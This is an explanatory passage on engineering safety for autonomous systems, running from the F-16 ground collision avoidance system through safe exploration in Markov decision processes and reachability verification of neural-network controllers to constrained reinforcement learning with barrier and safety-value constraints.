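The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which protects pilots. In May 2016, a student passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that the student later met the squadron that had tested the system.

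Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path of its single recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes control when that path would cut into the terrain plus a safety buffer, and keeps control until the aircraft is clear. Engineers call this a *latched* design. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the immediate violation ends, and can switch repeatedly between taking control and returning it.

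The collision-avoidance system's requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that this order seems backwards but report that it was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot in a study thought that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, which would leave them without its protection.

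The developers therefore had to find out how late a recovery could start. They defined the *time available* as zero at the last moment when a recovery would still just avoid the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so an automatic recovery that starts with less time available does not count as a nuisance. For the car at 20 m/s, the last moment comes 20 metres from the wall, and 1.5 seconds earlier the car is 50 metres away. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying that has smaller buffers and gives less protection.

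Auto GCAS keeps the aircraft in states from which one chosen manoeuvre can recover it, with a margin that pilots will tolerate. Other versions test more manoeuvres, and the related system for avoiding other aircraft tests nine. Each manoeuvre has its own set of recoverable states, and the aircraft is safe if its state is in at least one of these sets. A system with several manoeuvres can wait until only one of them still works and then use it.

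Auto GCAS must not activate during landing, during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. A landing aircraft approaches the ground on purpose, so a state that counts as a failure in one phase of flight can be the goal in another.

Auto GCAS has a good record so far. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. The same page reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft eventually.

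### Exploring without getting stranded

A predictive filter needs a model, but a robot in unfamiliar terrain has to act to learn one. Many exploration algorithms send the robot to places it has rarely visited. Their guarantees assume *ergodicity*, meaning that the robot can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. This assumption fails when a mistake is irreversible, such as a helicopter crash.

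Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn the assumption into a requirement. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robot explores with one policy until an operator recalls it at some random time, and then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy exists such that

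P(the robot gets home after the recall) ≥ δ.

The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings.

They reject three simpler definitions, including one based on a set of safe states. Suppose a rover has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each time it crosses a weak bridge. It survives two round trips with probability 0.81 and three with probability 0.74. If it must survive with probability at least δ = 0.8, it may make two trips but not three. Both plans visit the same states, so a safe set, which either contains the bridge or leaves it out, cannot allow one plan and forbid the other. The designer could add the number of crossings to the state, but that would enlarge the state space.

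Even if a way home exists in every world the rover considers possible, the rover may not be able to return safely. If one of two paths leads home and the other over a cliff, it has to be able to tell which is which. Averaging over the possible worlds can also overstate the chance of return. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be one that always opens or one that never does. In the averaged model, each push has a one-half chance of opening the gate, so ten pushes almost always succeed. In reality, there is a one-half chance that the gate will stay shut however often the rover pushes.

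Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore compute a lower bound on the probability of return, using the averaged model but subtracting a penalty wherever an action's outcome is uncertain. The algorithm first finds the best return policy, then the most informative exploration policy whose lower bound stays above δ. It repeats both calculations after every step.

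In a small grid world, the rover could drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time. One move was reversible for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so the rover's true probability of being able to return was 0.8. The algorithm overestimated the risk by a factor of two, which made it more cautious than necessary.

They then simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a 2 by 1 kilometre area of a map of Mars. They scored it by the reduction in its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

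| Required probability of return | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The unconstrained rover explored least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did just as badly, even at a required probability of 0.98. Among the constrained rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more, and at a required probability of 1 the rover could not explore at all.

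The algorithm plans again at every step, so the risk can build up. If each of 35 successive plans really carried a 2 per cent chance of stranding the rover, the rover would have a slightly less than even chance of never being stranded. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021) stress in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that an agent that is safe only with high probability at each step will eventually take a dangerous action. Their own guarantee limits the probability of any dangerous action over the whole run.

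### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, separate the question of whether a place is dangerous from the question of whether the robot can leave it. They assume that the robot knows where each action leads but not which states are dangerous. Each state has a safety score that must stay above a threshold, and the robot can measure it with some noise. It starts from a small set of states that are certain to be safe. A new state has to pass three tests before the robot may visit it:

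- its safety score is above the threshold with high probability;
- the robot can reach it in one step from a state it has already approved;
- the robot can get from it back to the approved states, passing only through states with safe scores.

The robot infers whether unvisited states are safe by assuming that the score changes smoothly. If the score at one place is at least 3, the threshold is 1, and the score changes by at most 0.5 per metre, then everything within 4 metres must be safe. Measurements there may let the robot approve places further away, so the approved set grows outwards. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robot never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy.

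They tested this on the same part of Mars, in a 120 by 70 metre area with a steep crater in one corner. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold limited it to 25. It explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. A version that skipped the return test soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target. Another ignored the safety scores, crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

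The proof does not fully cover this experiment. Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, because the required ones would have made the rover very cautious. They also had to tune the terrain model to get both safety and useful exploration.

### Getting home and staying safe are different

A system can avoid failure forever without being able to return to where it started. The braking car, for example, can brake but not reverse, so it can never go back. It is safe once it has stopped in front of the wall, but a rule that required it to return would forbid it to move at all.

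| Case | Can avoid failure forever | Can return home |
|---|---|---|
| Car without reverse gear stops before the wall | Yes | No |
| Rover sits on the floor of a steep crater | Yes | No |
| Delivery robot hits a pedestrian and drives home | No | Yes |
| Car with reverse gear stops before the wall | Yes | Yes |

Roderick and colleagues call places like the crater floor "safe islands", because an agent can stay there safely but cannot safely leave. They exclude such places so that the agent does not get stuck and do badly at its task forever. Requiring that the agent be able to return therefore protects its usefulness as well as its safety.

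The delivery robot is δ-safe under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition, which requires only that it can get home. They are concerned with failures that prevent a return, such as a helicopter crash. Their method can also limit the probability of leaving a chosen safe set, which would cover the case of the pedestrian. Turchetta and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring safe scores at every step of the way back.

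Being able to return home guarantees recoverability if the route avoids failure and the robot can stay safe at home forever. Home then serves as the terminal set in a predictive filter, so the proof above applies. The converse holds only if every state in the viability kernel has a failure-free route home, which is not true for the first car or the rover.

Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, objects to definitions based on return, because many irreversible changes are harmless or even desirable. Stirring cream into coffee is one. Dai calls a Markov decision process *recoverable* if the best achievable long-run average reward is the same from every starting state:

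max over states of g*(s) − min over states of g*(s) = 0,

where g*(s) is the best average from state s. A rover in the crater has lost nothing by this measure if it can do equally good science there.

Dai's definition depends heavily on the reward. A single loss doesn't change the average reward over unlimited time, so a robot that breaks an irreplaceable vase and then works as well as before counts as fully recovered. The definition suits damage that lowers future performance, but designers still need a failure set for one-off harm.

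### How much failure an agent has to see

An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings cannot be sure that even its first action is safe. If two possible worlds differ only in what one action does, the agent cannot tell them apart by trying other actions. Every safe exploration method therefore starts from some prior knowledge, and the agent fails less often when that knowledge is better.

The car can find the boundary without crashing if its controller already has the formula for stopping distance, v²/(2b), and only the braking rate b is uncertain. It can brake hard on an open road, measure b and calculate the boundary. Roderick and colleagues generalise this with analogies between situations, as when a tightrope walker practises a few feet above the ground. Turchetta and colleagues rely on a safety score that the robot can measure before it is in danger, whereas a signal that only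 registers crashes gives no such warning.

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) shows that an agent without a model, learning partly from its own failures, needs to learn only part of the safety boundary. A filter picks the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes, so the agent only needs to recognize dangerous actions that are at least as close to the proposal as that safe action. These dangerous actions, paired with the states where they arise, form the *critical set*.

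Suppose a policy proposes steering 10 degrees to the left, which would hit a pillar. Steering 20 degrees or more to the left is safe, and so is steering 25 degrees or more to the right. The nearest safe action is 20 degrees left, a change of 10 degrees. The filter must exclude every angle from straight ahead to just under 20 degrees left. It can wrongly allow 15 degrees right, because it will never select that action when 20 degrees left is closer. Massiani and colleagues prove that a learned constraint produces the best possible filtered policy exactly when it excludes the critical set, provided that it still allows the best safe actions.

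In a test of the idea on a simulated hovercraft with one state variable, the agent failed four times over 20 short episodes and 196 samples, the last time in episode 15. The learned constraint missed 43 per cent of the safe state–action pairs, but the resulting actions differed from the best ones by only 2 per cent of the action range on average. When the policy chose actions at random, it could pick any dangerous action, so the agent had to learn nearly the whole boundary.

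The reduction in samples applies to one fixed policy. If the policy changes, the critical set changes too, and the filter may start to choose actions it had wrongly classified as safe. Massiani and colleagues leave open how many new samples a policy change would require.

When some failures are unavoidable, engineers can count them. Dai's model has an operator return a stranded robot to its starting point and applies a penalty for each reset. In a small simulated environment, Dai compared two standard learning algorithms with a version that was given the effect of a reset in advance. That version earned more reward with fewer resets, and it never requested a reset while in the part of the environment with the best long-run reward. This approach only suits failures that an operator can undo, such as a robot stuck in a corner of the laboratory.

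## Proving where a trained controller can go

A safety filter can protect a machine from a policy that nobody understands, but it has to run at every step and may override useful actions. The alternative is to prove that the trained policy never causes a failure without a filter. Engineers have to show that the forward reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach under this policy, never overlaps the failure set. Because the policy is fixed, it doesn't matter whether some other action could avoid a failure.

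For the half-braking car, this takes one line of algebra. Suppose the car starts 45 to 55 metres from the wall, at 19 to 21 m/s. The worst case is 45 metres and 21 m/s, where the car stops after 44.1 metres, 0.9 metres short of the wall. When a trained network controls the car, there is no obvious worst case, and there are infinitely many starting states to try.

### Enclosing every trajectory

A verifier handles all the starting states at once:

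1. It encloses them in a simple shape, usually a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable.
2. It computes limits on the actions that the network can choose anywhere in the box.
3. It applies the equations of motion, with any disturbances, and finds a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. It checks whether the new box touches the failure set. If not, it repeats the process from the new box until it reaches the end of the time horizon.

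Each box may be larger than necessary, but it must contain every state the system can reach at that step. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proves by induction that such boxes are enough to establish safety. The first box contains every starting state. If a box contains every state the system can be in at one step, the next box contains every state it can be in one step later. So if no box touches the failure set, no trajectory does. If a box does touch it, the verifier can only return "unknown", because the system may not be able to reach any state in the overlap.

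Exact sets would avoid this ambiguity, but they usually take too much computation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's input can have either sign within the box, the verifier has to consider both cases. A controller with 16 such units has up to 2¹⁶ combinations of cases at each step, and up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, over ten steps.

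Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact sets for ReLU networks with memory, using a binary variable for each undecided unit. To reduce computation, they rank the undecided units by how much error a simpler approximation would add, then keep the binary variables for the units with the most error and approximate the rest. Smooth units are even harder to handle exactly, and Xie and Alanwar prove that the polynomial shapes in their verifier cannot exactly match the curve of even one sigmoid, a common S-shaped unit.

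### How a safe system can look unsafe

If a system has one state variable x, with the update x′ = x + u and the policy u = −0.5x, the state halves at every step. When x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that adds these two intervals computes that x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5. This range is too wide because it allows x = 1 to occur with u = 0.5, although the policy gives u = −0.5 when x = 1.

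| Step | True half-width | Half-width of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 7.6 |

If failure starts at 2, the verifier can prove safety for only one step, even though the system only moves away from failure.

*Linear bounds* keep the connection between x and u. The verifier bounds the action below and above by linear functions of x rather than by constants. Here both functions are −0.5x, so x′ = 0.5x and the enclosure shrinks exactly as the true set does.

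A ReLU unit is not linear, so its two bounds differ. For inputs between −1 and 1, the line 0.5x + 0.5 is always at or above the unit's output, and the line αx is always at or below it for any α from 0 to 1. Under the policy u = −ReLU(x), x′ lies between −1 and 0. Adding the intervals for x and u gives −2 to 1. Linear bounds give −1 to 1 with α = 0 and the exact range with α = 1.

The verifier α,β-CROWN works partly by choosing these slopes well. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain that it carries linear bounds backwards from the network's output to its input, which takes about as long as computing a gradient. The same calculation can include the equations of motion, so the bounds account for how the action depends on the state.

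### One step or many

Information can also get lost between steps. The *concrete* method draws a new box after every step and discards how the state variables depend on each other. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees around the origin. After one step the starting square has become a diamond, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight steps return every state to its starting point, but the eighth box is 16 times as wide as the original square. Engineers call this growth the *wrapping effect*.

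The *symbolic* method bounds the state after several steps directly in terms of the starting state. In this example, the eight rotations cancel when combined, so the method returns the original square. But the calculation contains a copy of the network for every step, so it takes more time and memory. Verifiers often run the concrete method first and use the symbolic one where the boxes are too loose.

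Another remedy is to use a more flexible shape than a box, such as a *zonotope*. A zonotope is a symmetric shape with parallel opposite sides, and it can rotate without growing.

### Splitting the problem

Even the best linear bounds may be too loose. Suppose a network commands no braking when its input x is below −0.5, full braking above 0.5, and a proportional amount in between. It can do this with two ReLU units:

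braking = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

For x between −1 and 1, the true output runs from 0 to 1. The best linear bounds on the two units give −0.125 to 1.125, or up to 112.5 per cent of full braking. If the verifier splits the range at zero, the bounds become 0 to 0.5 on the left half and 0.5 to 1 on the right. Both are exact because one of the two units is linear on each half.

*Branch and bound* repeats this as often as necessary. The verifier sets aside every piece it has proved safe and splits the others again. Li and colleagues describe a rule that splits along the variable whose width multiplied by its slope in the linear bound is largest. A graphics card can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, but the number needed still grows quickly with the number of state variables.

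Before it starts splitting, α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample, an input that violates the condition. It then returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

### Results on shared problems

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) combine these ideas in a verifier called CLIPPER, which can split the starting set, a network unit or a state in the middle of a trajectory. They tested it on 12 problems from the 2025 round of ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. The required property is true in eight of the problems, so a tool can prove it. It is false in the other four, where a tool counts as solving the problem if it computes the reachable set.

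| Tool | Problems solved, of 12 | True properties proved, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | 6 |
| CORA | 8 | 5 |
| immrax | 7 | 3 |
| OvertPoly | 4 | 3 |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | 3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | 1 |

CLIPPER verified a six-variable cruise controller over 50 steps in half a second. It took 79 seconds on a simple car model with four variables, while two older tools that also split the problem into cases took over an hour and over four hours. CORA took 13 seconds on the same model. CORA uses zonotopes, while CLIPPER reports boxes, and Akinwande and colleagues think the wrapping effect explains why CLIPPER is slower on problems where the vehicle turns.

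No tool verified either a 12-variable quadrotor over 50 steps or a spacecraft docking problem over 40 steps. The docking problem has only four variables, so the number of variables is not the only obstacle.

A verifier can also compute forward sets from the starting states and backward sets from the failure set, which leaves the enclosure fewer steps in which to grow. FABRIC, which Akinwande and colleagues developed earlier in 2026, does this, and used 47 forward steps and three backward steps for the car model. The system is safe if every forward set avoids the failure set and the last forward set also avoids every backward set.

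Proving that a system reaches a goal requires an under-approximation of the backward set, because an over-approximation could include states that miss the goal. FABRIC computes such an under-approximation, which contains only states that are certain to reach the goal.

With the largest network for the car model, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC, which adds a backward calculation, took 409 seconds to prove that the car avoided failure and 385 to prove that it reached its goal. On a six-variable aircraft model, FABRIC was up to 1.75 times faster at proving that the aircraft avoided failure but slower at proving that it reached its goal. On an easy problem with a moving cart, the backward calculation made FABRIC several times slower than forward analysis alone.

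### When the controller misjudges its position

The proofs so far assume that the network receives the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let the estimate be wrong by up to a chosen amount. They treat the controller and its sensors as one fixed system, and both the estimation error and the disturbance as opponents:

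V(x) = min{margin(x), min over disturbances and errors of V(next state)}.

This recursion has no maximum over actions, unlike the one for the viability kernel, because the policy determines the action. A negative V means this policy can fail from x, even if a better policy could not.

Lin and colleagues' first example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a network that estimates its position and heading from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and set the error limits to cover a given share of them. They could prove the aircraft safe for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the errors. At 99.7 per cent the original controller could leave the runway, but the analysis found other settings that stayed safe. The proof does not cover errors that exceed the limits.

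The second example is a rover driving in the dark, whose position error grows by 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Lin and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to bound a neural network's steering at every grid point, then solved for V on the grid. They could then calculate how long the rover could safely leave its lights off.

They also simulated the planner that the network had learned to imitate, with 10,000 runs from each grid point. These runs missed many unsafe states, because random errors rarely all push the rover the same way. In a simpler test with one obstacle, they compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that computes each step's reachable set from the previous one. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. The grid gives tighter results but limits the method to a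 few state variables.

### Planners that are too large to verify

A *generative motion planner* proposes whole paths, often from images or a written instruction. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) note in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* that these planners often have millions of parameters, while verification tools can handle only a few hundred neurons in a control loop. When they tried a planner with about 750 neurons, the enclosure grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

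They therefore verify a small network that follows the planner's paths. They fix one of these paths and bound every trajectory the network can produce while following it. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables, the network had two hidden layers of eight neurons. The proof covered 100 steps, or five seconds of flight, and took about 36 minutes.

The robot stores several verified paths in a library. When the planner proposes a new path, the robot follows the most similar one in the library. If each path drawn from the planner has probability p of being close enough to the new one, the chance that a library of C paths contains a close enough path is at least 1 − e^(−pC). With p = 0.1, 30 paths give at least a 95 per cent chance. This result assumes that there are no disturbances and that the new path and those close to it can be verified.

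In one test the planner was a vision-language model, which works from an image and a text prompt. When the robot followed the planner's paths directly, it was safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials, while every path in the library was provably safe from the same starting states. The proof covers the library and the small network, but not the planner. If an obstacle moves, the robot has to check the stored sets against the new surroundings.

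Nath and colleagues also ran a million simulations of a quadcopter passing an obstacle and found only seven collisions. The enclosure overlapped the obstacle straight away, which they present as certifying that a collision was possible. That conclusion follows from the simulated collisions, not from the overlap alone.

### What "unknown" means

Xie and Alanwar give an example of safe systems that a verifier fails to prove safe. They replace each smooth function in the system with a polynomial and add a bound on the error. The usual choice, a Taylor polynomial, is most accurate at the centre of the set and may be useless near its edges, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error across the whole set.

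A test compared Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials on two oscillating systems that had to stay within set limits for 100 steps and end near zero. None of 50,000 simulated trajectories broke these rules. With Taylor polynomials, the enclosures grew too large to be useful after 17 and 21 steps, and the verifier returned "unknown" for both systems. With Chebyshev polynomials of the same degree, it proved both systems safe. The "unknown" results were therefore due only to the method of calculation.

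A failed proof can still help engineers decide where to look. They can split the set further, try a tighter method or search the suspicious region for a real counterexample.

### From a few seconds to all time

A successful proof covers only the starting states, disturbances and equations that the engineers put into it. The ARCH-COMP comparison above, for example, used versions of the systems that move in discrete steps. A car at 20 m/s covers two metres in a tenth of a second, so it could pass through a thin obstacle between two steps without touching it at either step. Xie and Alanwar explain that a proof for continuous motion needs two more bounds, one on the error of the discrete-step model and one on the states between steps.

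Most of these proofs also cover only a fixed period. The half-braking car that starts 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s crashes after two seconds. A proof that covers only the first 1.5 seconds would succeed, even though by then the car can no longer stop before the wall.

A system that starts in an invariant set stays there forever, so the guarantee has no time limit. For a fixed policy, the action it takes from each state in the set must keep the system in the set, whereas a control-invariant set requires only that some allowed action does. In the example with x′ = 0.5x, all states between −1 and 1 move to between −0.5 and 0.5, so checking one step is enough to prove that the system stays between −1 and 1 forever. Adding intervals would not prove this, because the result, −1.5 to 1.5, does not fit inside the original range.

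For the half-braking car, the set d ≥ v²/10 is invariant. The margin d − v²/10 stays constant while the car brakes at 5 m/s², so a car that starts in the set never leaves it. If a neural network controlled the brakes, a verifier would have to bound its braking throughout the set. Most verifiers accept only boxes, but this set has a curved edge. Li and colleagues therefore check that, throughout a larger box, either the state is outside the set or the barrier inequality holds. If the set contains no failure states, a policy that passes this check is safe under both definitions from every state in the set, without a filter.

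To prove the controller safe, it is enough to show that the system avoids failure for a few seconds and then enters a small invariant set, like the terminal set of a predictive filter. The starting states do not all have to lie in one large invariant set. The half-braking car that starts 45 to 55 metres away at 19 to 21 m/s stops within 4.2 seconds, and a stopped car under this policy stays where it is.

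## Training a policy under each definition

Engineers can use a definition of safety during training as well as in verification afterward. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to maximize its total reward. In the braking task of Yang and colleagues, the reward at each step is minus the square of the braking rate. The highest possible total is zero, which a car gets by never braking, so a policy trained on this reward alone drives the car into the wall. Training also needs a constraint, and different constraints produce policies that are safe in different senses.

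### A budget for collisions

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It gives every state a cost, here 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise, and limits the expected total cost of an episode:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ · reward] subject to E[Σ γᵗ · cost] ≤ χ.

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and χ is the budget.

Any budget above zero allows some collisions. With χ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and episodes that end at the first crash, a crash after two seconds (20 steps) has a discounted cost of 0.82, so the policy may crash in up to 1.2 per cent of episodes. If it crashes after ten seconds, the cost is 0.37 and the limit rises to 2.7 per cent. Braking reduces the reward, so training pushes the policy to use the whole budget. The budget limits the average over starting states, so a policy can meet it even if it crashes every time from the fastest 1 per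 cent of them.

Ganai, Gong and colleagues argue in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a cost budget is not enough for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions, and that choosing χ often takes a lot of tuning. Budgets make more sense for damage that a machine can absorb. In the soft version of a volcanic course in *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, the agent may step on lava to collect items but loses health, while in the hard version the first contact ends the episode. Under hard constraints, a standard algorithm for constrained problems learned a safe policy in only one of the benchmark's environments, where the agent reached the bottom of a cave without falling.

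If the budget χ is zero, however, a policy meets it only if the car never collides, because costs are never negative. Yang and colleagues show that the states from which some policy can meet this budget are exactly those in the viability kernel, so a zero budget is equivalent to the recoverability definition.

### When a penalty is enough

Many algorithms enforce a budget through a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on the cost that rises while the policy exceeds the budget. Engineers often subtract a fixed penalty p from the reward whenever the machine fails instead. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that a fixed penalty is enough when the budget is zero. If p is above some finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and earns as much of the original reward as any safe policy can.

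The proof assumes that the system is deterministic and that a machine outside the viability kernel always fails within a fixed number of steps, T. For the car at speeds up to 20 m/s, T is 20 steps, because a car outside the kernel hits the wall within two seconds even under full braking.

1. Inside the kernel, a safe policy never pays the penalty, so its total reward has a lower limit that does not depend on p.
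2. Outside the kernel, every policy pays the penalty within T steps. If the reward per step lies between 0 and R, the total from there is at most R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − γ^T · p.
3. This upper limit keeps falling as p grows. Once p is large enough, leaving the kernel is worse than staying, whatever the machine could earn by leaving.
4. An optimal policy then stays in the kernel. It never pays the penalty there, so it maximises the original reward among the safe policies.

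If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and T is 20, their formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 25 for γ = 0.99, 82 for γ = 0.9 and 4.2 million for γ = 0.5. The penalty grows as γ falls because a crash 20 steps away is discounted more heavily.

If the penalty is high enough, one can also identify the kernel from the learned values. With γ = 0.99 and p = 50, every state inside the kernel has a value of at least 0 and every state outside it has a value of at most −22, so a threshold of −10 separates them.

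The theorem describes the result of perfect training, but the agent may still crash many times while it learns. Engineers usually cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty. A larger one does no harm in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that it can hamper exploration and cause numerical problems. The assumption about T can also fail in a model. A pendulum that starts just past the largest angle from which its motor can recover it falls very slowly at first, and the closer it starts to that angle, the longer it takes to fail.

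For a budget above zero, a penalty can no longer single out the best policy within that budget. In Massiani and colleagues' example, a machine can stay put for no reward or take a risky action that earns 1 and leads straight to failure. With their budget of 0.01 and discount factor of 0.1, the best policy takes the risky action 10 per cent of the time. Under a penalty below 10, the optimal policy always takes it, and under a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every mix of the two actions scores the same, including always taking the risky one.

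### Constraints on every step

Engineers can also impose a condition at every step instead of adding up costs. Three conditions are common:

- the policy must have no collision within the next n steps;
- the policy must satisfy a barrier inequality, which limits how fast the margin may shrink;
- the safety value function must still be zero or above after the next step.

The barrier inequality enforces the fixed-set definition, and the condition on the safety value function enforces the recoverability definition. A finite look-ahead enforces neither.

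With a look-ahead of half a second, for example, a car at 20 m/s can meet the constraint until it is 8.75 metres from the wall, because full braking covers that distance in half a second. But the car needs 20 metres to stop. A reward for not braking encourages it to coast to 8.75 metres, and it then hits the wall at 15 m/s even under full braking.

### Feasible now and feasible forever

The feasibility theory of Yang and colleagues explains when a training constraint goes wrong in this way. It compares the real constraint, that the car must never crash, with the easier-to-compute constraint that usually replaces it in training.

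A state is *initially feasible* if some policy can meet the training constraint from that state at the current step. It is *endlessly feasible* if the policy can also meet the constraint at every later step, whichever permitted actions it takes. The theory has to cover every permitted action because the reward determines which ones the policy learns to take.

The table applies these definitions to the braking car in continuous time.

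| Look-ahead | Closest initially feasible distance at 20 m/s | Highest endlessly feasible speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8.75 m | 5 m/s |
| 1 s | 15 m | 10 m/s |
| 2 s | 20 m | 20 m/s |

A car at 5 m/s can stop within half a second, so a half-second look-ahead always detects a collision while the car can still avoid it. A faster car is not endlessly feasible even a kilometre from the wall, because the constraint allows it to coast until it can no longer stop in time. As the look-ahead grows, the initially feasible set shrinks towards the viability kernel and the endlessly feasible set grows towards it.

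Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, if a training constraint is weaker than the real one, weakening it further can only enlarge the initially feasible set and shrink the endlessly feasible one. This is because a weaker constraint permits more policies, and a state is endlessly feasible only if none of them leads to an unsafe state. Tightening a constraint that is already stricter than the real one also shrinks the initially feasible set, but it does not necessarily shrink the endlessly feasible set.

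The optimal policy is guaranteed to be able to keep meeting the constraint from every endlessly feasible state. It may also be able to do so from other states in the kernel, if the reward happens to make it brake early, but never from states outside the kernel.

Ideally, the initially and endlessly feasible sets both equal the kernel. An engineer then only has to check whether the policy can meet the constraint now. The two sets are equal for a valid barrier function, though they may be smaller than the kernel, and all three sets are equal for the exact safety value function.

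A partly trained network may not yet meet its constraint, so Yang and colleagues also define both kinds of feasibility for individual policies. Engineers can use these definitions to follow a network's progress during training.

### Braking under each constraint

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on the braking car using a planner and a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each controller used four constraints in turn: a finite look-ahead, a barrier function, a safety index and the safety value function. To find the feasible sets, they ran an episode from every state on a grid of distances and speeds.

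The planner's avoidable crashes with a short look-ahead fit the theory. As the look-ahead got longer, the initially feasible set shrank and the set of states from which the planner stayed safe grew, until at ten steps both were almost the same as the kernel.

Under the barrier constraint, the two sets were identical at every value of k. Both expanded as k fell from 0.5 to 0.05, and at 0.05 they matched the kernel. The safety index also reached the kernel with well-chosen parameters, and the safety value function reached it without tuning.

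Training maximised the reward in states where the policy was feasible. In all other states, it minimised the constraint function at the next state, which steers the car back towards safety. The table compares the network after 10 and 10,000 training iterations.

| Training constraint | Iteration 10 | Iteration 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead of ten steps | Both sets small; fast cars crash | Close to the planner's sets |
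| Barrier function, k = 0.05 | Both sets small and nearly equal; cars brake too cautiously or break the constraint | Close to the kernel |
| Safety index | Initially feasible set much larger than the endlessly feasible one | Endlessly feasible set close to the kernel |
| Safety value function | Initially feasible set much larger than the endlessly feasible one | Endlessly feasible set close to the kernel |

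The safety index and the safety value function only require the next state to be in the safe set. A fast car far from the boundary passes this test even if the untrained network will never brake. Engineers who monitor a half-trained policy under a reachability constraint therefore learn little from checking single steps and have to run whole episodes. A barrier function also limits how quickly the car approaches the boundary, so a bad policy violates it sooner.

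As with the filters compared earlier, the car brakes sooner under the barrier constraint at k = 0.05 than under the reachability constraint, although both use the same limit and protect the same set.

Earlier braking is not necessarily worse, even by the reward in this task. Stopping from 10 m/s at full braking takes ten steps and reduces the reward by 1,000, while braking half as hard takes 20 steps and reduces it by 500. A far-sighted policy could still brake early under the reachability constraint, which only fixes the last moment at which braking can start.

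### Learning the safety value along with the policy

The braking experiments are an easy case because the car has only two state variables and Yang and colleagues could write down a formula for its safety value function. They had no such formula for the simulated unicycle, which has four state variables and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² and turn at up to 45 degrees per second. One network learned the safety value function while another learned the policy, using the discounted equation described earlier.

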